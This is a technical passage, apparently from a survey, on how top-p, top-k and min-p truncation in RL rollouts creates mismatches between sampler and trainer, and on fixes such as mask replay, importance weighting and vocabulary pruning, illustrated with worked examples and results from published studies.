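In their 2025 releases, verl and OpenRLHF sampled by default at temperature 1 with top-p at 1 and top-k off. vLLM's sampling parameters had the same defaults. TRL's GRPO trainer defaulted to temperature 0.9 and top-k 50 in early 2025, then switched to temperature 1 with top-k off. Two teams that used TRL's defaults a few months apart could therefore have trained with different sets of available tokens. Because defaults can change again, reporting the library version is more informative than reporting only that a run used the defaults.

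A model's files can override the engine's default sampling settings. Many models come with a generation_config.json file containing the developer's recommended settings for ordinary use, and vLLM has loaded this file automatically since version 0.8.0 (March 2025). The file for Qwen3-8B sets temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. If a training program requests text from this model on a vLLM server at temperature 1 but doesn't specify top-p or top-k, the server uses the file's values for both. The server then samples with both cutoffs, even though neither appears in the training program's settings.

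Whether this happens depends on how the library calls the engine. If it builds a complete parameter object in Python, that object sets every field and the file has no effect. The risk is greater when the library sends requests to a server, as many setups for training agents do, because a request can omit fields. Users can avoid the problem by setting top-p to 1, top-k to −1 and min-p to 0 in every request, or by starting the server with the option `--generation-config vllm` so that it ignores the file. They also need to turn off any repetition penalty in the file, which keeps every token possible but changes the probabilities.

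### How to detect a hidden cutoff

The quickest way to check a run's sampling settings is to read the server's startup log, where vLLM lists any defaults it took from the model's file, and to print all the parameters for one real training request. Someone who has only the finished rollouts, or who doesn't trust the log, can test the samples directly.

One way to test for a suspected top-k cutoff is to sample the first token 10,000 times from a prompt with many plausible first tokens, such as a request for a random first name. Top-k 20 can produce at most 20 different tokens, while full sampling from a flat distribution would produce far more. The test fails if the model strongly prefers a few names, so it helps to look at the raw probabilities first.

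Top-p requires a different test because the number of tokens it keeps varies. For each sampled token, the test adds up the full-softmax probabilities of all tokens ranked above it, computed at the sampler's temperature. Under top-p 0.95, this sum is always below 0.95, because the sampler excludes any token ranked after the running total reaches that threshold. Under full sampling, the sum is 0.95 or more whenever the model draws from the tail beyond that point. If that tail holds 0.1 percent of the probability on average, 100,000 sampled tokens should include about 100 such cases, and finding none would be almost conclusive evidence of a cutoff. Small numerical differences between the engine and the trainer may put a few sums just past the boundary even when there is a cutoff, so a sharp drop at 0.95 matters more than a count of exactly zero.

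The engine's log-probabilities can also show whether a run sampled with full support, provided that the user requests the processed version. At temperature 1, a token's processed log-probability exceeds its log-probability under the full softmax by −log Z, where Z is the retained mass. This gap is never negative, and it is zero under full support, apart from numerical noise, and about 0.03 when Z is 0.97. By default, vLLM returns raw log-probabilities, which show no gap even when sampling was truncated, so someone who looks only at those could wrongly conclude that the run had full support.

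### How common is full support?

Of the runs in the table, only the one by Yang and colleagues explicitly keeps the full vocabulary. They turned off both cutoffs to meet the support condition their analysis assumes. DeepSeek-V3.2, MAI-Thinking-1 and the Gemma study all use a cutoff. R1's recipe lists a temperature but no cutoff, so that run may also have kept the full vocabulary.

If DeepSeek sampled without a cutoff for R1, it changed its practice within a year. For V3.2, it combined top-p with mask replay, arguing that top-p keeps extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. Microsoft AI adopted the same combination, with a p of 0.97 as a compromise between exploration and the overhead of transferring the masks. Among the smaller studies already described, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* trained with top-p 0.95, while Cheng and colleagues set top-p to 1 for the samples they needed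 from a frozen model. Published runs therefore follow no common standard, and there are far too few of them to estimate what share of all runs use a cutoff.

Truncation is probably also less common than published reports suggest. Developers who use top-p have to handle the mismatch it creates, which gives them a reason to write about it, while those who leave it off may never mention it. A report that doesn't mention cutoffs is therefore some evidence that the run sampled from the full distribution. That evidence is weak if the run called its inference engine through a server, because the developer may not have known that a cutoff was on.

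OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not published the temperature, cutoffs or group sizes they use to train their flagship models. The Gemma study comes from Google DeepMind, but a top-five setting in an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model doesn't show which settings the company uses to train Gemini.

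## What goes wrong when the sampler and the trainer use different distributions?

If the sampler applies a temperature or cutoff but the trainer uses the plain softmax, part of each update doesn't depend on which tokens earned the reward. Microsoft AI found that such a mismatch can make training diverge within a few steps. Developers can remove this part of the update by applying the sampler's settings in the trainer too, or by sampling from the plain softmax. Importance weights can also remove it if the mismatch comes from temperature, but not if it comes from a cutoff.

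### A push that no reward explains

Write μ for the distribution the sampler draws from. Statisticians call 1[j = s] − π(j), the factor that multiplies the advantage in the update to logit j, the score. As the example of the Gemma study showed, its average over the sampler's draws is

μ(j) − π(j)

This is zero under full sampling. With a cutoff at T = 1 it is

π(j) × (1/Z − 1) for a kept token, and −π(j) for an excluded token

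A constant positive reward, like the one in the Gemma study, therefore makes the kept tokens more likely, while a constant negative reward makes the excluded tokens more likely, however good or bad they are.

The average score also equals the derivative of log Z with respect to logit j. A constant positive reward therefore trains the model to put more probability inside the current cutoff, and a constant negative reward trains it to put more outside. These changes can build up because the sampler computes a new nucleus each round. If the three logits are free parameters, a constant positive reward eventually raises A's probability above 0.95. Top-p then keeps only A, and training keeps raising A's probability until it is nearly 1.

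GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward has no effect there. The push comes back once the rollouts have diverged, because the advantages in a given context no longer sum to zero. Averaged over the sampler's choices in one context, logit j moves in proportion to

μ(j) × (advantage of j − average advantage) + average advantage × (μ(j) − π(j))

The first term compares the available tokens with each other, and it is the whole update if the trainer also uses μ. The second term is the drift that the mismatch adds. The average advantage is positive in contexts that mostly lead to correct answers and negative in contexts that mostly lead to wrong ones, so the drift makes excluded tokens less likely along successful rollouts and more likely along failed ones.

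In the earlier group of four rollouts, the successful one had an advantage of +1.73 and the others had −0.58. Suppose each rollout later reaches a different context with the three-token distribution, and none of them samples C there. Before multiplying by the learning rate, C's logit still falls by 0.052 in the successful rollout's context and rises by 0.017 in each of the others.

The drift is easiest to see where the nucleus holds a single token. The sampler always picks that token there, so the rollouts contain no information about whether another would be better. A full-softmax trainer still raises that token's probability after a success and lowers it after a failure. Full sampling produces these updates too, but occasional draws of other tokens cancel them on average, and the cutoff removes those draws. In Wang and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3-8B, top-p 0.95 would have left only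 one token at half the positions or more. Each update at these positions is tiny because the top token already has nearly all the probability, but all of them in a given rollout go in the same direction.

### When the trainer ignores the temperature

The same formula applies when rollouts use temperature T but the trainer computes log-probabilities at T = 1. The table gives the average score for each token in the three-token example, with temperature applied before the cutoff.

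| Rollout settings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cutoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | +0.028 | +0.002 | −0.030 |
| T = 0.6, no cutoff | +0.083 | −0.056 | −0.027 |
| T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | +0.100 | −0.070 | −0.030 |
| T = 1.2, no cutoff | −0.051 | +0.031 | +0.020 |
| T = 1.2, top-p 0.95 | −0.006 | +0.036 | −0.030 |

With positive rewards and no cutoff, a low rollout temperature sharpens the model's distribution and a high one flattens it. The effect compounds because the updated model generates the next rollouts.

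An experiment in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows failures in both directions. The method trains a reasoning model to write shorter answers. The model answers each mathematics question eight times, and the trainer raises the probability of every answer that is correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. The trainer ignores all other answers and subtracts no baseline, so every reward is positive and nothing cancels the drift.

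At T = 1, the method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 across five benchmarks, while accuracy went from 59.0 to 59.9 percent. At T = 0.3 and T = 0.6, answers became too short, and accuracy declined or collapsed. At T = 1.2 and T = 1.5, the training loss rose steadily and the runs never converged. The loss is the negative log-probability of the model's own answers, so it should rise if the model's output distribution is getting flatter.

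Zhao and colleagues explain both failures by noting that rollouts at any temperature other than 1 come from a different policy than the one being trained. But their runs also used top-p 0.95, and they describe no mask in the trainer, so even their stable run at T = 1 had a mismatch, though probably a milder one. In the example, top-p 0.95 pushes A up by 0.028 at T = 1 and by 0.100 at T = 0.6. Because all the rewards were positive, the drift from the cutoff also lowered the probabilities of the excluded tokens, which brought the trained policy closer to the sampling policy.

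The simplest fix is to divide the trainer's logits by the same T before softmax, so that the two distributions match and the average score is zero. Importance weights of π(s)/μ(s) on each sampled token also bring the average score back to zero in principle, because a temperature leaves every token with nonzero probability.

PPO's clip can spoil this correction if the trainer mistakenly uses the weights as the clipped ratio. The clip blocks rewards when the ratio is above a band, here 0.8 to 1.2, and penalties when it is below. At T = 0.6 without a cutoff, the weights are 0.92 for A, 5.0 for B and 8.8 for C, so B and C start far above the band. A success that used either of these rare tokens then doesn't reinforce it, while a failure that used B is penalized at five times the usual weight. At T = 1.2 the bias reverses. B's weight is 0.69 and C's is 0.60, so the trainer ignores failures that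 used them but still rewards successes.

### When the log-probabilities come from the wrong distribution

The denominator of the ratio can be wrong too. An inference engine may return raw or processed log-probabilities, from before or after temperature and cutoffs, and the trainer may use a full softmax or one with the sampler's mask. At T = 1 and before any update, the four combinations give these ratios for a kept token:

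| Engine returns | Trainer's softmax | Ratio | If Z = 0.97 | If Z = 0.5 | Drift from the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Processed | Full | Z | 0.97 | 0.5 | Yes, slightly smaller if Z is near 1 |
| Raw | Masked | 1/Z | 1.03 | 2 | No |
| Processed | Masked | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Using raw log-probabilities with a full softmax for both the sampler and the trainer is the easiest mistake to miss. The ratio is 1, so the logged difference between them is zero, but the drift is not reduced.

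Using raw log-probabilities from the sampler with a masked softmax in the trainer causes a different error. The score averages to zero, but the ratio is too high. At an uncertain position where a tight top-k keeps only half the probability, the ratio starts at 2, so clipping at 1.2 blocks every update that would reinforce the sampled token. If the sampler returns processed log-probabilities and the trainer uses a full softmax, the ratio starts at 0.5 there, so clipping at 0.8 blocks every update that would penalize the token.

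The choice of distribution also affects rules that discard old data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops a rollout with a negative advantage if the average of log(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold, where π_old is the probability the inference engine returns and π is the probability under the current policy. This protects training from failures that the current model would no longer produce. If the engine returns log-probabilities computed after the cutoff but the trainer uses the full softmax, a cutoff that removes 3 percent of the probability at each token would add about 0.03 to this average even if the weights had not changed. The rule could then discard failures only because the sampler used a cutoff. Applying the same cutoff mask to the trainer's softmax removes this error.

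Some trainers recompute the old log-probabilities themselves instead of using the engine's values. This gives clean ratios but hides any difference between the two systems. Yang and colleagues switched from recomputed values to the engine's own in their study of stale rollouts. In the setting where the sampler received new weights at every training step, the switch raised the variance of the log-ratio from 0.00026 to 0.00032. They attribute the increase to differences between the engine and the trainer that recomputation had hidden.

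### Divergence in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI ran into this mismatch while training MAI-Thinking-1 on rollouts sampled with top-p 0.97. Training could diverge within a few steps when gradients flowed through the logits of tokens outside the nucleus. The developers fixed this with mask replay, which they report substantially reduced the divergence between the sampler's and the trainer's policies.

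It doesn't explain why the divergence was so fast, but the negative advantages are a plausible cause. Microsoft AI's filter on success rates ensures that every group contains failed answers, and the drift raises the probability of excluded tokens at positions along those answers. Its loss also gives every token in the batch equal weight, so long answers count for more than short ones. If failed answers tend to be longer, the drift raises the probability of excluded tokens more than it lowers it. The trained policy then puts more probability on tokens the sampler never draws, which widens the gap between the two policies.

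Two other findings fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues' run at T = 1 was stable with a tighter cutoff and no negative rewards, although their much smaller model, 3,500-token limit on answers and ten times lower learning rate may also have helped. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that failures from a policy far from the current one can mislead or destabilise training, and its filter drops only rollouts with negative advantages. A direct test would run Microsoft AI's recipe without the mask, once with all rollouts and once with only the successful ones.

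The overhead of storing and moving the masks kept Microsoft AI from choosing a larger p. It gives no figure for this overhead, but we can estimate how much data is involved. A mask with one bit for each of the 200,019 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes about 25 kilobytes per position, or 3.2 gigabytes for a rollout of 128,000 tokens. If we instead list only the kept tokens, at four bytes each, the same rollout needs about 5 megabytes with an average of 10 kept tokens per position. It needs about 108 megabytes with an average of 211, the number that top-p 0.95 kept in Garcés Arias and colleagues' tests on human text.

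Microsoft AI tested the finished model at T = 1 with top-p 0.97, so it may well have used T = 1 for rollouts too. If it used another temperature, the trainer would have to apply both that temperature and the mask, because the mask removes only the mismatch caused by the cutoff.

### Stray foreign words

The cutoff also helped with another source of instability. As Microsoft AI allowed longer answers, the model began to mix words from other languages into its reasoning. These passages coincided with spikes in the divergence between sampler and trainer, and eventually destabilised training.

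The developers first added a reward for staying in English. It starts at 1, falls by 0.005 for each non-English word, and has a weight of 0.5 in the total reward, so one stray word lowers a rollout's total by 0.0025. They then found that top-p sampling was about as effective as this reward at preventing single, unlikely foreign tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that combining top-p with mask replay kept the model's language consistent during training.

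A cutoff can stop isolated slips into another language because a foreign word usually has a very low probability in the middle of an English sentence. It is less likely to stop a model that has already switched languages, because the next foreign word may then be the most probable token. Both developers used a language reward as well as the cutoff.

### From "Keep Sampling Mask" to mask replay

Microsoft AI credits the method to DeepSeek, whose December 2025 paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls it "Keep Sampling Mask". DeepSeek adopted it because truncation gave the old and current policies different sets of possible tokens, which violated the assumptions of importance sampling and destabilised training. DeepSeek gives no measurements from a run without the masks. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier version of training a policy on its own top-p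 set, in which the set comes from a periodically updated copy of the model.

With mask replay, the ratio for a sampled token s becomes

[π_new(s) / Z_new] / [π_old(s) / Z_old]

Here, Z_new and Z_old are the total probabilities that the new and old policies give to the same saved set of tokens. Before any update, the ratio is 1. The score for a kept token is 1[j = s] − π_new(j)/Z_new, which averages to zero under the sampling policy, so the drift disappears. If the sampler also used a temperature T, the trainer divides the logits by T before applying the saved mask.

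DeepSeek uses a similar fix for another mismatch. Its model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The inference engine and the trainer can choose different subnetworks for the same token, so DeepSeek saves the inference engine's choice and reuses it in training. It found this crucial for stable training.

### Why importance weights can't replace the mask

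A natural alternative is to keep the full softmax in the trainer and use importance weights to correct for the cutoff. But as the first example of these weights showed, every kept token at a position has the same weight, Z, and an excluded token has none because it never appears in a rollout. At T = 1 with unchanged parameters, the average weighted score is therefore

Z × (μ(j) − π(j))

When the cutoff keeps 97 percent of the probability (Z = 0.97), correct importance weights remove only 3 percent of the drift. In the three-token example, a constant reward of 1 lowers C's logit by 0.029 with the weights and by 0.030 without them.

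The weighted update equals the update the trainer would compute under full sampling if every excluded token had an advantage of zero. That assumption is harmless where the average advantage is also zero, as at the first token of a GRPO group. It makes excluded tokens look worse than the tokens the sampler can draw in a context that leads to success, where the average advantage is positive, and better in a context that leads to failure, where the average is negative.

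Another problem is that the weight of a complete rollout of n tokens is the product of its n token weights, which can be close to zero when n is large. GRPO avoids this by weighting each token separately, while Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) weights the whole rollout by the nth root of the product. With either method, the excluded tokens are still missing from the rollouts.

Truncated importance sampling replaces each importance weight r with min(r, c), where c is a fixed cap, so that a few tokens can't dominate an update. "Truncated" refers to the weights, not the vocabulary. The method can't repair a top-p or top-k cutoff. Before the policy is updated, the cutoff gives every sampled token a weight of Z, the total probability of the tokens it keeps. Z is never above 1, so a cap above 1 doesn't change these weights.

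The cap does matter after sampling at a low temperature. At T = 0.6 without a cutoff, B has a weight of 5.0 and C has a weight of 8.8. A cap of 2 would leave B with about 40 percent of the credit it should get on average and C with about 23 percent. The cap limits noise, but it also removes part of the correction for the tokens that the sampler draws too rarely. It is still milder than the ordinary clip, which would block those tokens' rewards completely.

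Yang and colleagues tested truncated importance sampling on stale rollouts. When the sampler received new model weights only every 8 training steps, plain GRPO and GSPO both peaked and later collapsed. Neither collapsed when the importance weights were capped. The cap barely changed the best scores on the 2024 AIME, which went from 30.17 to 31.46 percent for GRPO and from 31.46 to 31.21 percent for GSPO. At the end of training, the average mismatch for GRPO was 0.0169 with the cap and 0.0110 without it, so the cap seems to have limited the damage from the mismatch without reducing the mismatch itself. Each result comes from a single run on a test of 30 problems.

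Microsoft AI also caps its ratios, but at 50, to handle extreme cases that the ordinary clip does not limit, such as a token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen sharply since the sampler drew it. The cap reduced spikes in the size of the gradient.

### Sampling without a cutoff

The third repair is to turn truncation off, as Yang and colleagues did. The remaining divergence between their sampler and trainer was on the order of 0.001. A cutoff that keeps a share Z of the probability at a position adds −log Z to the divergence there, measured from the sampler to a full-softmax trainer. Removing 0.1 percent of the probability would therefore add about 0.001. A top-p cutoff of 0.97 can add up to about 0.030 at a position, though it often adds much less.

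The study doesn't test whether full sampling trains a better model than mask replay, because it includes no run with top-p below 1. It also reports the temperature inconsistently, as 0.95 for the main experiments and 1.0 in two later passages. If the rollouts used 0.95 and the trainer used 1, a small temperature mismatch would remain. In the three-token example, that mismatch would cause a constant reward of 1 to push A up by about 0.013.

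Full sampling doesn't protect against stale weights either, since the plain GRPO and GSPO runs that collapsed had no cutoff. Yang and colleagues' remedy, the Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region, selects up to a tenth of the tokens in each batch, choosing those where the sampler and trainer differ most. It then shrinks the clip band for those tokens to less than half its normal width on the side where the ratio has already moved away from one. Combined with GSPO and replay of the expert choices, it scored 35.83 percent when the sampler got new weights every step and 34.79 percent when it got them every 8 steps. The same combination without the adaptive band scored 34.00 and 33.13 percent.

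For the three-token example with unchanged weights, the repairs compare as follows:

| Trainer and sampler | Average push on C from a constant reward of 1 | Can a rollout contain C? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95, full softmax, no repair | −0.030 | No | Possible instability |
| Top-p 0.95, full softmax, importance weights | −0.029 | No | Most of the drift remains |
| Top-p 0.95, mask replay | 0 | No | Storing and moving the masks |
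| No cutoff, full softmax | 0 | Yes, 3 percent of the time | Unlikely tokens, including poor ones, enter the rollouts |

### What mask replay leaves untrained

Mask replay stabilises training by computing the correct update for a model that can choose only among the tokens each saved mask kept. The limit set by the cutoff therefore remains, even if a removed token would have earned the highest reward.

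Mask replay also makes changes outside the nucleus harder to detect. Suppose updates from other contexts raise C from 0.03 to 0.10 while A and B keep the same odds relative to each other. A's true probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.835, but its share of the saved set stays at 0.928, so the masked ratio is still exactly 1. This ratio doesn't trigger clipping, and a divergence measure computed with the mask shows no change. If Microsoft AI measures divergence with the masked policy, some of the reduction it reports could come from that choice of measure. With top-p, the change is usually hidden only temporarily. A and B now add up to only 0.90, so the next nucleus includes C. Top-k would keep excluding C for as long as it ranked below the top k, however much probability it gained.

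The cutoff therefore matters after training too. Microsoft AI tested its model with the same top-p of 0.97 that it used for the rollouts, so the tests measured the truncated policy it had trained. Without a cutoff, such a model would draw tokens from outside the nucleus up to 3 percent of the time at each position. Training never directly rewarded or penalized those tokens in that context, and no rollout from the latest weights included a continuation after one.

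## Does removing unlikely tokens help or harm what the model learns?

Removing unlikely tokens can stabilise training, and in one small study it also seemed to make short runs more efficient. Experiments don't yet show whether it stops a model from learning something useful, because they measure average accuracy, not which solutions the model can still find. The oldest argument for removal is that a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives reinforcement learning too many choices. A more recent argument is that the sampler and the trainer assign probabilities that differ most for unlikely tokens, even when neither applies a cutoff.

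### An early mask that lags behind the model

In 2022, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* introduced Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), an extension of PPO. The researchers suspected that the number of possible tokens, about 50,000 for GPT-2, was a main cause of unstable training.

NLPO uses a second copy of the model, called the masking policy. At each position, the copy computes a next-token distribution and selects the top-p set, usually with p = 0.9. The current model then samples only from that set. PPO updates only the current model, and the copy receives the current model's weights every μ iterations.

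This delay is the main difference from ordinary top-p. If training raises an excluded token's probability, the sampler still can't draw it until the copy gets new weights. The kept tokens may also total less than 90 percent of the current model's probability, because the mask is based on an older version of the model. The researchers think the mask helps by keeping the model close to what was likely under a recent version of it, whereas the usual penalty keeps it close to the original model. Their pseudocode computes PPO's ratio from the unmasked policies, so we can't tell from it whether the trainer also applied the mask.

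The mask was tested on a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier scored each 48-token continuation for positive sentiment. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Mask setting | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.579 ± 0.021 | 32.5 |
| p = 0.3 | 0.588 ± 0.019 | 32.5 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.588 ± 0.010 | 32.4 |
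| p = 0.7 | 0.619 ± 0.013 | 32.4 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.637 ± 0.013 | 32.7 |
| No mask (PPO) | 0.605 ± 0.023 | 33.5 |

The mildest mask (p = 0.9) gave the best score, while masks at 0.5 or below did slightly worse than no mask. The gain at p = 0.9 is small compared with the variation between runs. In another comparison from the same study, NLPO scored 0.611 and PPO 0.602. Human raters gave the two methods almost identical scores for sentiment (3.61 and 3.58) and coherence (3.49 and 3.46).

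The sentiment score also varied with the delay. It was 0.594 at μ = 1, 0.622 at μ = 10, 0.637 at μ = 20 and 0.603 at μ = 50. The μ = 1 version didn't beat PPO. Its copy is never more than one iteration old, so its mask is close to the ordinary top-p that current training runs use.

All runs in this task, including those without a mask, used top-k sampling with k = 50, so the experiment compares one cutoff with a tighter one. It can't show what the tokens below the top 50 would have contributed.

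A second task shows how a mask can do harm. A T5 model with 220 million parameters had to write a sentence using a given set of words. When the reward was CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, PPO starting from the original T5 reached a CIDEr score of 6.88 and NLPO only 3.96. When the researchers first fine-tuned T5 on example sentences, the scores were 15.5 and 15.7. They explain that a mask from a model not trained on the task removes the wrong tokens. But when the reward was METEOR, another overlap measure, NLPO did slightly better than PPO even without the fine-tuning.

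### Disagreement about the tail

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for removing unlikely tokens. The inference engine and the trainer load the same weights but add numbers in different orders and round them differently. So they assign the same token slightly different probabilities, even if both use a plain softmax at the same temperature.

Suppose these rounding differences change each logit by at most ε. For a small change, the difference between the two log-probabilities of token a is

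Δ_a = −(1 − p_a) × ε_a + Σ_{k≠a} p_k × ε_k

where p_a is the token's probability and ε_a is the change in its logit. The first term is at most ε(1 − p_a) in size. So is the second, because the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − p_a. Together they give

|Δ_a| ≤ 2ε(1 − p_a)

The difference is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of a token and can approach 2ε when the token is very unlikely. With ε = 0.01, the difference in the three-token example is at most 0.002 for A, 0.0186 for B and 0.0194 for C. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the maximum is about 0.02.

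The bound is therefore different for A and C, but nearly the same for C and a token 30,000 times rarer. It doesn't justify a cutoff at any particular point in the tail. Li, Xu and colleagues describe the tail as a region of unbounded divergence, but under their own assumption the difference in log-probability never exceeds 2ε.

Their second argument concerns which tokens the sampler draws. If rounding happens to raise a rare token's probability in the inference engine, the engine is more likely to draw it. The rare tokens that appear in rollouts therefore tend to be ones whose probability the engine has overestimated. For independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ², the most likely overestimate in log-probability is about

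σ² × [(1 − p_a)(1 − p′_a) + Σ_{k≠a} p_k × p′_k]

where p′ is the inference engine's probability. This is close to zero for a token the model is nearly certain of, and between σ² and 2σ² for a very rare one. If σ is 0.1, a sampled rare token is typically about 1 to 2 percent too probable in the sampler. These errors tend to have the same sign, so they add up over a long rollout instead of cancelling.

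### A very low threshold

Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning applies min-p in both the inference engine and the trainer. Its threshold is e^−13, so it keeps every token that is at least 2.3 millionths as likely as the top token. This is about 22,000 times lower than the common min-p setting of 0.05. The inference engine and the trainer each compute their own set of allowed tokens, whereas mask replay gives the trainer the set that the inference engine used. If the inference engine samples a token outside the trainer's set, the importance weight is zero.

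Li, Xu and colleagues say that the threshold keeps every linguistically or mathematically plausible token, but the earlier measurements of first tokens suggest an exception. The threshold would exclude the twentieth most likely opening in the Gemma model, although rare openings in that study led to correct answers nearly as often as common ones. It would keep the twentieth opening in the Qwen model.

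The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-14B-Base, using mathematics problems and allowing answers of up to 16,384 tokens. They trained with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and used groups of 16. Every version discarded a rollout if the importance weight of any token fell below 0.0001. They measured accuracy on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

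Without further correction, the divergence between sampler and trainer grew rapidly and training collapsed early. Capping the importance weights left a persistent mismatch and weaker results. With pruning, the divergence stayed stable throughout the run. The best version combined pruning with masked importance sampling, which discards data whose weight crosses a limit instead of capping the weight. Its peak score was 26.55 percent higher than the uncorrected run's. The wording suggests that this is a relative gain, which would raise a peak of 20 percent to about 25 percent.

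The experiment is good evidence that the combination prevented a collapse, but the gain is weaker evidence for the effect of pruning alone, because the combined version had two corrections and the baseline had neither. The baseline's peak also came from a run that soon failed. Li, Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the test has only 30 problems.

### When the bias bound is informative

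Pruning changes the objective, because the trained model can no longer choose from its full vocabulary. Li, Xu and colleagues give a limit on how much this can change the expected reward:

|J_pruned − J| ≤ R_max × T × (1 − Z_min)

J is the expected reward with the full vocabulary, R_max is the largest possible reward, T is the number of tokens in the output, and Z_min is the smallest probability mass retained at any position. The proof adds up the probability removed at each position, which accumulates over long outputs, as described earlier.

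If the maximum reward is 1, the two expected rewards can't differ by more than 1, so any bound above 1 is useless. At 16,384 tokens, the bound drops below 1 only if the cutoff removes less than about 0.006 percent of the probability at every position.

| Most probability removed at any position | Bound for 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.00001% | 0.0016 |
| 0.0001% | 0.016 |
| 0.001% | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 16 |
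| 3% (the limit for top-p 0.97) | 492 |
| 5% (the limit for top-p 0.95) | 819 |

Pruning at e^−13 may well fall in the first few rows. Li, Xu and colleagues state that the retained mass is effectively 1 in nearly all contexts, but they give no measurements, and the threshold alone doesn't guarantee it. In the worst case for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, every token except the top one is just below the threshold, and pruning removes about 26 percent of the probability. Real distributions are unlikely to look like this, but measuring Z directly would show how much probability pruning removes in practice.

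The argument doesn't extend to ordinary top-p, because the bounds for top-p are hundreds of times too large to be informative. These large bounds also don't show that top-p is harmful, since the remaining wordings may earn the same reward.

Even a tiny bound only compares expected rewards for the same weights, so a cutoff that barely changes the current objective can still change what the model eventually learns. Suppose an opening token has a probability of one in a million and is the only one that leads to a reward. Removing it lowers the expected reward by 0.000001. But full sampling would draw the token about 8 times in 1,000 batches of 8,192 rollouts, which gives training a chance to reinforce it.

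### Reweighting instead of removing

If unlikely tokens are a problem because the training and inference engines assign them different probabilities, the trainer can also keep the tokens and adjust how much each one counts. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this called calibrated importance sampling.

Let p be the trainer's probability of a sampled token and q the inference engine's, so the importance weight is k = p/q. Yu and colleagues rewrite this weight as

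k = p + (1 − p) × e^d

where d is the difference between the token's log-odds in the two engines. The formula is exact, and it contains the same factor 1 − p as the bound above. For a token with p near 1, even a large d barely moves the weight. For a rare token, the weight is almost equal to e^d.

They then measured d on about 12 million sampled tokens from a mixture-of-experts model. Its typical size changed by less than a factor of two between tokens with a probability near 1 and unlikely tokens, while the typical deviation in log k changed by a factor of about 320,000. The two engines' log-odds therefore differ by similar amounts at every level of confidence, and the softmax makes the difference look much larger for unlikely tokens.

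A fixed cap on the weight ignores this and mostly affects unlikely tokens. Calibrated importance sampling caps e^d at a constant 1 + λ, which gives a cap on the weight that depends on the token's probability:

weight = min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p))

With the default λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.23 for a token with p = 0.03 and 1.23 for a token with p = 0.90. If the trainer gives the first token a probability of 0.03 and the inference engine gave it 0.01, its weight is 3. The calibrated cap doesn't change that weight, while a fixed cap of 2 would reduce it by a third. If the trainer gives the second token 0.90 and the engine gave it 0.60, its weight is 1.5, which is under the fixed cap, but the calibrated cap lowers it to 1.23. The method stops tightening the cap above p = 0.995, because it would otherwise act on rounding in the stored log-probabilities.

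Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and tested them on five sets of math problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three runs. The IcePop method ignores any token whose weight falls outside a fixed band.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 35.83 ± 1.08 | 68.26 ± 0.27 |
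| Exact weights | 32.48 ± 1.21 | 35.47 ± 0.34 | 68.72 ± 0.30 |
| Fixed cap | 31.40 ± 2.47 | 36.02 ± 0.51 | 69.14 ± 0.30 |
| IcePop | 34.18 ± 0.55 | 36.73 ± 0.73 | 68.99 ± 0.51 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.78 ± 0.25 | 37.16 ± 0.73 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

The calibrated cap had the highest average for all three models, but it beat the next best method by less than 0.7 points each time. Yu and colleagues found a larger effect when they tightened the fixed cap. On the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 affected 4.3 percent of tokens, close to the calibrated cap's 3.8 percent, but average accuracy fell to 8.9 percent, below the untrained model's 28.9 percent. They attribute the failure to the fixed cap's effect on low-confidence tokens. If they are right, taking credit away from unlikely tokens can badly damage training even when the sampler can still draw them.

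Another test is relevant to Li, Xu and colleagues' claim that overestimated tokens cause the instability. When the inference engine overestimates a token, the weight k is below 1 and reduces that token's influence. Raising the smallest of these weights gave overestimated tokens more influence and cut average accuracy from 34.8 to 6.0 percent, which is consistent with the claim. But the extra influence can't fully explain the drop, because the uncorrected run gives all overestimated tokens a weight of 1 and still scored 31.0 percent.

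The assumption that rounding changes logits by a small, bounded amount holds reasonably well in Yu and colleagues' measurements of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In that model, Qwen1.5-14B, only 0.003 percent of the logits they compared differed by more than 0.5, and the largest difference was 1.0. In the mixture-of-experts model, 9.9 percent differed by more than 0.5, and the largest difference was 10.5. With an ε that large, the bound would allow an unlikely token's weight to exceed a billion. The differences were larger in this model partly because the two engines chose different experts at an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers. Yu and colleagues compared only the 256 most likely tokens at each position, so their measurements don't show how large the differences are for the very unlikely tokens that pruning removes.

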